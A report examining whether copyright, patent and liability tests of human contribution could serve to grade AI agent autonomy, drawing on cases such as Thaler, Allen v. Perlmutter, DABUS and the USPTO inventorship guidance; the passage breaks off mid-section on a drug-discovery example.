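# Can legal tests of human contribution measure how autonomous an AI agent is?

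## Autonomy, capability and the legal idea of human contribution

An AI agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without human involvement in a given use. An agent that works through the night while its user sleeps is more autonomous than one that waits for a person's approval before every step. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that their autonomy levels rose in parallel. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Some of these thresholds concern tasks that a model can complete on its own. Researchers have also proposed scales of autonomy levels, which run from an agent that a person steers at every moment to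 one that nobody steers.

Lawyers have long dealt with questions about the same division of labour. When a photographer uses a camera, an engineer relies on a laboratory assistant or a firm sends out a driver, someone may later have to decide how much each contributed to the photograph, the invention or the accident. Copyright, patent and agency law each have tests for this. This report calls them contribution tests because they depend on what a person, as opposed to a machine or another actor, supplied to a result. If courts can use such tests to separate a person's part from a machine's, perhaps safety researchers could use them to say how autonomous an agent was.

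### Capability, agency and autonomy

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that computer scientists have used it in disparate ways since the 1970s, and they compare two current company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasises language models that direct their own processes and tool use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes agents in its explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy".

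Definitions that make independence part of being an agent make autonomy harder to measure, because closely supervised agents become hard to classify and the least autonomous ones start to be excluded. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a plainer definition: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. With a goal added, that definition is sufficient here: an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, however closely people supervise it.

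Capability is what such an agent could do if allowed. Researchers usually estimate it by scoring the agent's success on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

Agency is harder to define. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) borrow a definition from philosophy, "the capacity to act intentionally", and apply it loosely, counting any impetus for an action as an intention. In practice, an agent's tools set most of the limits on its agency. A model that writes excellent code but cannot run it has high capability and little agency.

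Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision that developers can vary while keeping the model, tools and surroundings fixed. In one of their examples, an agent has low agency but high autonomy because it can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for its user's opinion has high agency but low autonomy.

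Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn the distinction into two five-level scales and describe two systems, each high on one scale and low on the other. Their "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step. Their "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation all day and posts briefings, but cannot alter any record. They caution that although the two properties are defined separately, a sensible design sets them together, because an agent that people rarely correct is reliable only if its reach is narrow.

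Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how autonomy can change while almost everything else stays the same. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, it asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, it works without routine prompts, and a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The user can switch between the two modes during a session.

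Suppose a programmer sets the agent to fix a fault, approves each edit for ten minutes, then switches to auto mode and goes to lunch. The agent's capability has not changed, because its model and tools are the same. Its agency has barely changed, though the classifier may block something the programmer would have allowed. But its autonomy has increased a great deal. Anthropic can also make this change without a new model. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise.

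Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so on their account an agent supervised by a machine might count as closely involved with its user. Because legal tests concern people, the autonomy that matters for a comparison with law is freedom from human involvement. Review by a classifier does not reduce that autonomy.

Usage data suggest that at the start of 2026 people were granting agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Anthropic found that a typical uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that a current Claude model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured running time and METR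 measured task difficulty. The trend in the longest stretches is better evidence. They nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly, whereas one would expect jumps at each model release if capability alone were driving the growth.

### What the legal tests were built to decide

Legal tests of human contribution fall into three families, each of which settles a practical question. Copyright tests determine whether anyone owns a work and, if so, who. Patent tests determine whom to name as the inventor. The third family determines who pays for harm. It includes agency law, which applies when one person acts on behalf of another (the principal), and the rules that make employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work.

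In the literature on AI, "agency" means the capacity described above, but in law it means a relationship between two parties. An AI agent is not currently a party to anything, because it has no legal standing of its own.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that authorship, inventorship and liability have for centuries rested on the often unstated assumption that someone can trace a creative work or a harmful act back to a human being. The families of legal tests still serve different purposes. For example, a person who starts an agent and leaves it unsupervised might not own the text it writes but still owe damages for harm it causes.

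One reason for a safety researcher to use legal tests of human contribution is that the older ones have been tested in many lawsuits, where money was at stake and each side had a reason to find the weak point in the other's account of who did what. Autonomy scales have had no comparable testing. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which scores AI systems on seven dimensions, acknowledges that its developers built it alongside the systems they first meant to score, so a high score may partly reflect a resemblance between the scale and those systems.

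The tests also concern the right party, the human, since autonomy is a matter of how little the human does. On the face of it, a test of human contribution could therefore measure autonomy too, with less contribution counting as more autonomy.

Legitimacy is another possible reason to use legal tests. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a general case for using law in AI safety. They point out that private companies write most of the specifications that now govern AI behaviour, often with little public scrutiny, whereas legal rules in a democracy ideally come from open and accountable institutions. Law also has established methods for applying old rules to new technology. These arguments could also apply to autonomy levels, which companies may otherwise define for themselves. But Kolt and colleagues discuss how AI systems should behave, and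 do not argue for using law to measure how independently those systems behave. They also warn that some legal concepts made for humans, such as intent, may not suit AI systems.

### What a usable measure needs

Autonomy cannot be measured directly. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the one political scientists face with democracy or ideology. These concepts are abstract and disputed, so researchers have to measure them through things they can observe. The paper criticizes AI evaluation because people tend to go straight from a vague idea to a test, without first stating what they mean to measure and which observations bear on it. Four requirements matter most for measuring autonomy, including by a legal test.

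One is observable inputs. Whoever applies the measure must be able to see the facts it depends on, such as who approved an action, who wrote the plan and how often a person stepped in. But a visible fact may be a poor sign of what matters, and a log full of human approvals can contain very little human judgment. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they turn down 39% of the plans they are shown. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. That figure may overstate everyday carelessness, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making a case for fewer prompts.

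The problem is worse near the top of the scale. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* tests idle systems by removing every outside trigger and observing whether any activity continues. It has no equally strict test for systems working on a task. The paper acknowledges that some of its highest ratings rest on judgment because the scale cannot clearly distinguish self-direction from elaborate rule-following.

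A measure of autonomy must also rank agents from less to more autonomous. An ordinal scale, which ranks things without requiring equal steps between them, would do for most purposes. But any ranking draws on several observations, and these may conflict. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with some 750 sessions behind them. This suggests that experienced users supervise less, yet they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in the style of supervision, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a scale needs a rule for weighing approvals against interruptions, and the data do not provide one. Lassiter and Bent describe three ways in which researchers have defined levels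 of autonomy so far: by the tasks the agent can perform, by the agent's role towards its user, and by the user's role towards the agent. Feng and colleagues take the third approach.

Then the people who apply the measure have to agree. A common statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For ordered scales, the formula can count a small disagreement less heavily than a large one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.80 where a score decides whether a company may deploy a system or has complied with a rule. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation he surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He picked the papers to illustrate known kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole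 field.

Raters can agree closely when they classify written statements about autonomy. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted software developers' written answers about how much AI autonomy they would accept onto a five-level scale, and three raters reached an alpha of 0.93. Statements of preference are probably easier to sort than the record of a long session in which a person and an agent both changed the plan. All six published assessments on *The Autonomous Agency Scale* come from single raters, one of them a developer scoring their own system, so nobody knows whether a second rater would agree. Caban also points out that raters who all see the same distorted evidence can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

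Last, the measure must be linked to the risk it is meant to track. Wallach and colleagues use the term predictive validity for the general idea that a good measurement should help predict something outside itself. A safety framework has no use for an autonomy grade that is unrelated to harm, and autonomy and risk don't always rise together. Anthropic had its Claude model score nearly a million individual agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the pattern fits the distinction between autonomy and agency, because how much damage an action can do depends heavily on what the agent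 can reach.

### Four views

Views on this question and related ones fall into four groups. The most hopeful is that contribution tests can grade autonomy, because they already sort cases by how much a person controlled or conceived and could sort uses of an agent the same way. A rival view is that researchers should measure autonomy directly, from what agents and their users do in evaluations and in ordinary use. A third, more pessimistic view is that the tests fail once a system uses its own judgment, because nobody can then reliably separate the human's part from the machine's. Mukherjee and Chang supply the main legal argument for this view, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) approaches it through an impossibility theorem. The fourth view is that the law assigns responsibility without measuring autonomy, because a court's task is to find the person who gets the right or bears the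 cost, however much the machine did.

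## Copyright: did a person control the expression?

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Two painters can both paint a shipwreck at dawn, as long as neither copies how the other painted it. *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing by the U.S. Copyright Office, gives the example of a person who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The person supplies the topic and style, which are ideas. The system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, which are expression.

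Only a person's share of the expression counts towards authorship, not the effort they put in. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone earns a copyright, though it also said that the level of creativity required is extremely low.

American courts first applied this test to a machine in 1884. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a printing company argued that a photograph had no human author because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and prompted the sitter's expression, and those decisions had shaped the picture.

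Disputes between people who commission work and people who carry it out are a closer match for AI agents. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) collects several. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woand told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. The court held that she was not an author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in such detail that only transcription remained. The court held that he could be the author, although the printer had made the copy. The two cases differ in how much the other party had to work out, which seems close to autonomy.

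### The United Kingdom: an author for works that have none

Section 178 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates with no human author. Section 9(3) nevertheless treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author.

The best-known application is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), in which the maker of an arcade pool game called *Pocket Money* sued the makers of rival games. The program assembled each frame from stored images while someone played, so nobody had drawn the frames themselves. The High Court judge held that, if the frames were computer-generated works, their author was the game's designer, who had devised how the elements looked, worked out the rules that produced each frame and written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill and had made none of the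 arrangements. Nova still lost because the rivals had taken only ideas, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2007.

Authorship of the frames therefore went to the person who had set everything up beforehand, not to the player at the controls when they appeared. It isn't obvious how this carries over to generative AI. The law firm RPC, in its piece *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, expects the author usually to be whoever enters the prompt. But the prompter could also be compared to the player, and the company that built the model to the designer. One difference is that the designer of *Pocket Money* had decided what its balls and table would look like, whereas a model's developer has no particular picture in mind.

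Section 9(3) remains in force, but Parliament may repeal it. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* proposed removing protection for wholly computer-generated works and keeping it for works that people make with AI assistance. Most respondents to the consultation question on this favoured removal. According to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, the consultation also showed that the provision was uncertain and that few people relied on it. The government has not committed to a date for removal and says it will keep monitoring how people use the protection.

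If Parliament repealed the special rule that protects works with no human author, British courts would have more reason to ask about human contribution. Today copyright can protect a work with or without a human author, so it matters little whether the work has one. After repeal, a work without a human author would get no protection, and people would start to litigate over whether AI had only assisted a human author.

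### The United States: no human author, no copyright

American copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. His application described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which contains provisions that make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

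The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Other appeals courts can still disagree, though none has so far.

*Thaler* is not much use for measurement because it was an easy case. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed, which puts the case at the bottom of any scale of human contribution. The court expressly declined to decide how much an AI system may contribute before the human stops being the author. On the same facts, a British court could well have named Thaler as the person who made the arrangements.

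### What a person has to add

The U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report addressed the harder cases, which lie between a person who does everything and a person who does nothing. The Office distinguished using AI as a tool that assists an author from using it as a stand-in for human creativity. It wrote that this distinction "depends on how the system is being used ...". One company had proposed sorting outputs by the type of AI platform that produced them, but the Office did not take this up. Its approach fits the difference between autonomy and capability well, since the same system can assist an author in one use and stand in for human creativity in another.

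The Office concluded that prompts alone did not give a person enough control over the result, at least with the technology then generally available. Prompts mostly convey ideas. A system may omit things the user asked for, add things nobody mentioned, and produce a different result each time it is given the same prompt. As an example, the Office prompted an image generator for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the details the prompt did not specify: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and facial expression, the clothes under its robe and a stray human hand.

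The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had urged the Office to be less strict and count a person as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their own conception. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, allowed that such cases might exist but expected them to be rare because it is so hard to predict what output a prompt will produce. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times amounts to control.

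It did accept three other kinds of contribution. A person can feed in a work of their own, such as a drawing, that remains visible in the output. They can also select and arrange machine-made material creatively, or modify it creatively afterwards. In each case, copyright covers only what the person added.

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney, through trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In 2023 the US Copyright Office cancelled the book's original registration and issued a narrower one. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of pictures and words on each page, but not in the pictures. The Office added that hand edits to individual pictures could also be protected.

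Jason Allen applied to register all of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a state art competition. He made it by entering prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four images. Allen eventually chose one, asked for variations on it, chose again, then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying image. He declined, the Office refused the application, and he sued.

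Allen argues that chance has never barred copyright in photographs, and that an artist may adopt a happy accident. In reply, the U.S. Copyright Office pointed to Midjourney's own documentation, where the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produces twelve images of green, owl-shaped pitchers that differ in shape, shade of green and eye colour. The Office reasoned that the prompter did not decide what the picture looks like if one prompt can produce such different pictures. It compared Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. Allen never disclosed his prompts, which he said would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody could check how closely the image followed them.

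A footnote in the same filing matters more for AI agents than the main argument. The Office said nothing suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. He could accept an image as it was or try again. The Office also said the case did not concern newer models, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. The answer could therefore be different when a person's corrections accumulate, as they do with present-day agents.

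The court has not yet ruled, as far as the public record shows. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in late May. The Artificial Inventor Project's litigation page, *Allen v Perlmutter*, listed no decision at the end of August.

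### China: prompts can be enough

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached the result that Allen wants. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu published it without permission alongside an online article. The court found that Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both after seeing early results until the picture suited him. It held that these choices reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement, that the picture was a work and that Li was its author. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70.

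Chinese courts have since become stricter about evidence. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs that she had made with Midjourney, because she could not reproduce the pictures or supply the original record of how she had made them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim supported only by a later reconstruction of the process. Neither ruling abandons the principle in *Li v. Liu*, but claimants must now show the choices they made, most naturally with a log.

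Li and Allen both wrote prompts, adjusted settings and rejected results until one pleased them. The Beijing court treated Li's accumulated choices as his expression, while the Copyright Office treats such choices as ideas, no matter how many a person makes.

### The case for a scale

The table orders these cases from those where a person fixes the expression to those where a person only starts the process, and gives the American result for each.

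| What the person did | Example | What US copyright covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the details and left only transcription | The maps in *Andrien* | The whole result |
| Supplied a work that stays visible, or creatively edited the output | A drawing fed into an image generator | The person's own part |
| Selected and arranged machine-made pieces | The pages of *Zarya of the Dawn* | The arrangement, not the pieces |
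| Described the result and picked one | Allen's Midjourney image, on the Office's view | Nothing |
| Started the system and did no more | Thaler's image | Nothing |

The best argument for using copyright law to measure autonomy is that the three countries disagree mostly about where protection should begin, and less about how to rank human contributions. Under American law, describing a work and picking among the outputs is not enough. The Beijing Internet Court set a lower threshold, which someone who describes the work and keeps good records can meet. British law, for now, sets the threshold at the bottom of the ranking. The threshold is a policy choice about whom to reward, so a safety researcher could ignore it and keep the ranking. The ranking would be useful without any court changing its position, and a company could not easily bend it in its own favour, because it comes from disputes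 unrelated to safety.

The owl pitchers suggest a procedure, which is to hold the person's input fixed, run the system many times and see what changes. The person did not decide anything that varies between runs. An evaluator could test an agent this way by giving it the same instructions twenty times and comparing the plans it chose.

The procedure has a flaw, though. Although varied results are good evidence that the person lacked control, repeated results are weak evidence that they had it. According to the Copyright Office's own report, Midjourney users can set a "seed", a number that initialises the process, and then get nearly identical images whenever they repeat a prompt. Someone who types 123 as the seed makes the picture repeatable without deciding anything in it.

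The order also becomes unclear in the row where most use of AI probably falls. According to NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, the creator of Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character now at the centre of an American lawsuit, made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Allen used at least 624 prompts. A Chinese court might well rank Allen's contribution higher, if he had records of it. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, the two belong on the same step because neither controlled the expression. An autonomy scale would need to distinguish a person who steered for weeks from one who steered for 15 minutes, and the American test disregards that difference by design.

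### Where the scale breaks down

The British rule is the least promising as a measure because it takes so little to satisfy. If typing a prompt counts as making the necessary arrangements, then nearly every use of an agent has an arranger, whether that person typed one line and left the agent to run or spent the day rewriting its plans. The rule identifies an owner for the work but doesn't establish how much that person did, only that nobody else did more. After *Nova*, the arranger may even be a designer who wasn't present when the work was created.

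The American test is much more detailed about contribution, but it applies to each element of a work separately. When the Office told the court in Allen's case that authorship is not a binary inquiry, it meant that a person may own some parts of a work and not others, not that works receive a grade. *Zarya of the Dawn* has human text, machine pictures and a human layout, and nothing in the law combines these into a single number. The Office requires only a brief statement separating the human material from the rest, not the proportions of each. Applied to a long coding session, the test would likewise treat some parts as human and others as not. This assumes that someone can tell the parts apart, which Mukherjee and Chang dispute.

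An evaluator could invent a rule for adding up the elements, but a deeper problem is that copyright law by design excludes much of what keeps an agent under control. Goals, plans and constraints are mostly ideas. A manager who tells an agent which problem to solve, which method to use and which systems to leave alone has restricted it a great deal, but may have contributed no expression. Approving the result does not count as authorship either. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, a builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that the builder was not an author.

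However, approval is the main difference between a closely supervised agent and an unsupervised one. The programmer in the previous section switched Claude Code to auto mode before lunch. If the agent wrote all the code, the programmer contributed none of the expression before or after the switch. A copyright scale therefore gives both periods the same score, although the agent's autonomy rose sharply.

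A defender of the scale could answer by also counting ideas and approvals. That would probably make it a better measure of autonomy, but it would no longer be the measure copyright law uses. Nobody has tested the amended version in court, and court testing was a large part of the reason for borrowing from the law.

Copyright tests also don't apply to many of an agent's actions. An agent that transfers money, deletes a database or changes the settings on a pump may produce no creative work, so there is no expression for a person to control.

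## Patents: did a person conceive the invention?

A patent protects a new product or process, regardless of the words or drawings used to describe it. A person's proposed way of solving a problem can therefore count as a contribution in patent law, even though copyright law disregards it as an idea. This makes patent law a closer match than copyright law for AI agents, whose users mostly supply goals, methods and limits.

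### Conception and reduction to practice

American patent law divides inventing into two stages. The first is conception, which courts define as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The second, reduction to practice, usually means building the invention and showing that it works. Conception is what makes someone an inventor. An engineer who works out a new valve in full and hands the drawings to a machinist is the inventor, even if the machinist does all the cutting and testing.

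The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines patent applications, restates how complete the courts expect an inventor's idea to be in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). The inventor needs a particular solution, not just a general goal or a research plan. Someone with ordinary skill in the field should be able to carry it out without extensive research or experiment. The inventor must also know every element of the invention as set out in the patent's numbered claims, each of which defines something the owner can stop others from making, using or selling. Since nobody can look inside a mind, the test is whether the person could describe the invention in detail.

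The law allows inventors to have help. In an 1853 case about the telegraph, the US Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was still its inventor even though he had taken information and advice from experts.

Sometimes, though, the helper is an inventor too. *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) set the test for joint inventors. It is a decision of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals. A joint inventor must meet three requirements, known as the Pannu factors:

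- They contributed significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to reducing it to practice.
- Their contribution was not trivial when set against the whole invention.
- They did more than explain what people in the field already knew.

A person who fails any one of these does not qualify as an inventor. Joint inventors don't have to work at the same time, and they don't have to contribute equally or to every claim.

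*In re VerHoef* (2018) concerned a dog harness. VerHoef saw that its cord had to connect to the dog's toes, and another person, Lamb, proposed how to connect it. The Federal Circuit held that Lamb's solution was a significant contribution, so VerHoef was not the sole inventor. The court also declined to endorse the theory that a person can be the inventor by keeping "intellectual domination" over a project.

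### The DABUS rulings

Stephen Thaler, who tried to register his Creativity Machine as the author of an image, also applied in several countries to patent an emergency light beacon and a food container with a fractal wall. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of both and maintained that he had not helped conceive them.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected the American applications because of the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and uses "himself or herself" in describing the oath that inventors must swear. The USPTO had not challenged Thaler's account of the facts, so the judges never examined what DABUS had done. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance.

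The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) under British legislation, which defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to whatever it produced. Here too, nobody had investigated whether DABUS made the inventions. Lord Kitchin pointed out that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and said the outcome "might well have been different" if he had. Thaler could perhaps have won with the same machine and the same container by describing his own part differently.

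Thaler tried something close to that in Germany. The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) confirmed that only a natural person can be an inventor, but it allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The judges considered the note legally irrelevant. They rejected another version, in which the patent's description said that DABUS created the invention, because that cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor.

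Under the German ruling, a person can be the inventor if they significantly influenced the overall success, even where the applicant thinks the AI system made the main contribution. The court listed several contributions that might be enough: making or owning the system, programming or training it for the purpose, starting the search, and choosing among the results. It did not rank them or decide which are enough, so the list does not provide the steps of an autonomy scale. The court could leave the matter open because it assumed that some human contribution always exists, since as of June 2024 no system looked for inventions without human preparation or influence. If that is still true, every agent's inventions involve some human contribution, so its presence cannot be used to compare how autonomous the agents are.

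In its own DABUS case, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court (2025) observed that as an AI system becomes more autonomous, people influence the result less and their contribution becomes harder to identify. The decline in human influence supports using inventorship as a measure of autonomy, but the difficulty of identifying people's contribution suggests that the measure would be least reliable for the most autonomous agents.

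### The USPTO's graded test of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the USPTO to explain how it would treat inventions that people make with AI, a question *Thaler v. Vidal* had left open. The USPTO published its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* in February 2024.

The USPTO applied the Pannu factors, which courts had used to compare people with one another, to a single person working with an AI system. That person had to contribute significantly to every claim in the patent, and examiners were to reject any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. The USPTO reasoned that patents exist to reward human ingenuity, and that patents on inventions made without it could block later human inventors. It accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them.

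The guidance included five principles for judging whether a contribution was significant. The table rearranges them by what the person did.

| What the person did | Enough to be an inventor? |
|---|---|
| Owned or oversaw the AI system | Not by itself |
| Presented the system with a problem | Probably not |
| Recognised that an output was an invention | Not necessarily, least of all if its use was apparent to people in the field |
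| Worded a prompt to draw out a particular solution | Possibly |
| Designed, built or trained the system to solve a specific problem | Possibly |
| Improved the output significantly | Possibly |
| Carried out a successful experiment with the output | Possibly, in some situations |

This is probably the closest patent officials have come to a scale of human contribution to AI-assisted work, but it has two broad groups rather than seven steps. The guidance doesn't rank training a system above writing a careful prompt, or either above improving the output. The USPTO said there was no bright-line test and told examiners to judge each claim on its facts. To help them, it published two worked examples. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2024), these concerned a transaxle for a remote-controlled car and a compound for treating cancer.

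Patent lawyers also disagreed about how much AI systems were contributing. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the USPTO that humans still made the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was becoming creative enough to make patentable contributions while the human merely directed it towards a solution.

### Why the USPTO dropped it

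In November 2025, after 21 months, the USPTO withdrew the guidance in full. It reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and that an AI system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. The factors therefore do not apply when one person works with an AI system. When several people work together with AI, the factors still apply, but only to determine which of those people are joint inventors.

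The USPTO now treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. Even if they generate ideas, they are tools of the human who conceived the invention. Examiners are to ask whether that person meets the standard for conception that applies to every invention. They generally presume that the person named as inventor in the application is the actual inventor.

Policy also played a part in the change. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) quotes the USPTO as saying the change implements a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, note that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the reversal to the change of administration and expect examiners to read those decisions more flexibly, in favour of granting patents.

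As written, the new standard could be harder to meet, because a sole inventor must have conceived everything in each claim, while the 2024 guidance required only a significant contribution to each. An agent might supply one essential element, and its user might read the output, understand it and apply for a patent. Courts have held that a person who learns of someone else's invention and appreciates it has not conceived it. But if the agent is only a tool, the element did not come from another person. The USPTO did not explain whether the user can then adopt the agent's idea as their own.

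The USPTO objected to the graded test because a machine isn't a person, a reason unrelated to how much the machine did. It did not complain that examiners applied the test inconsistently or that the test put cases in the wrong order. The objection therefore doesn't show that the test measured contribution badly, and a researcher could keep the 2024 list as a rough guide to which contributions matter.

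But the reversal does weaken the case for basing autonomy levels on current patent law. If every AI system is a tool, patent examiners have no reason to distinguish one that looked up a boiling point from one that ran a research project for a month. Patent guidance can also change when the agents have not. In November 2025, a company that had based its autonomy levels on the Pannu factors would have had to either abandon those levels or keep a test the USPTO had rejected.

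### What the courts can still do

Neither version of the guidance binds the courts. The USPTO stated in 2024 that its guidance lacked the force of law, and according to an article on Mondaq, the 2025 version does not change court precedent. A court can still invalidate a patent years after an examiner approves it, if the owner sues a competitor and the competitor disputes who invented what.

The Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), which did not involve AI, shows that a mistake in naming inventors can have serious consequences. In 2013, the owner of Fortress, which sells railings, had the idea of a cable railing that arrives as a ready-made panel. An employee sketched it, but the prototype's cables rotated when tightened. Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, of a Chinese quality-control firm, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress obtained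 two patents, naming only its owner and its employee as inventors.

Fortress sued Digger Specialties in 2021, and Digger learned during the case what Huang and Lin had done. Fortress agreed that both were joint inventors. It found Lin and added him, but Huang had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details. A court can correct the list of inventors only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard. On 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that Huang was one of those concerned, that Fortress therefore could not correct the patents, and that both patents were invalid. Fortress filed its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) a month later.

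Digger had a strong reason to find out who had solved the problem with the cables, but the inquiry stopped once Huang counted as an inventor. Nobody had to work out whether he had contributed 5% of the invention or 50%, because the answer would not have changed the result.

It is also unclear how much scrutiny an AI agent's contribution would get. If an agent had suggested the changes to the cables, Fortress would not have omitted an inventor, because an agent can't be one. Digger would have had to argue that the people named on the patents never conceived that part of the railing. The success of that argument would depend on whether the court accepted the USPTO's view of AI as a tool.

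### Three instructions to a drug-discovery agent

A chemist might use an agent that designs molecules, has a robotic laboratory make them and tests them on tumour cells. Under a 1991 Federal Circuit decision, a person conceives a new compound only if they have both an idea of its structure and a workable method of making it. Whether the chemist meets that standard depends on what she tells the agent.

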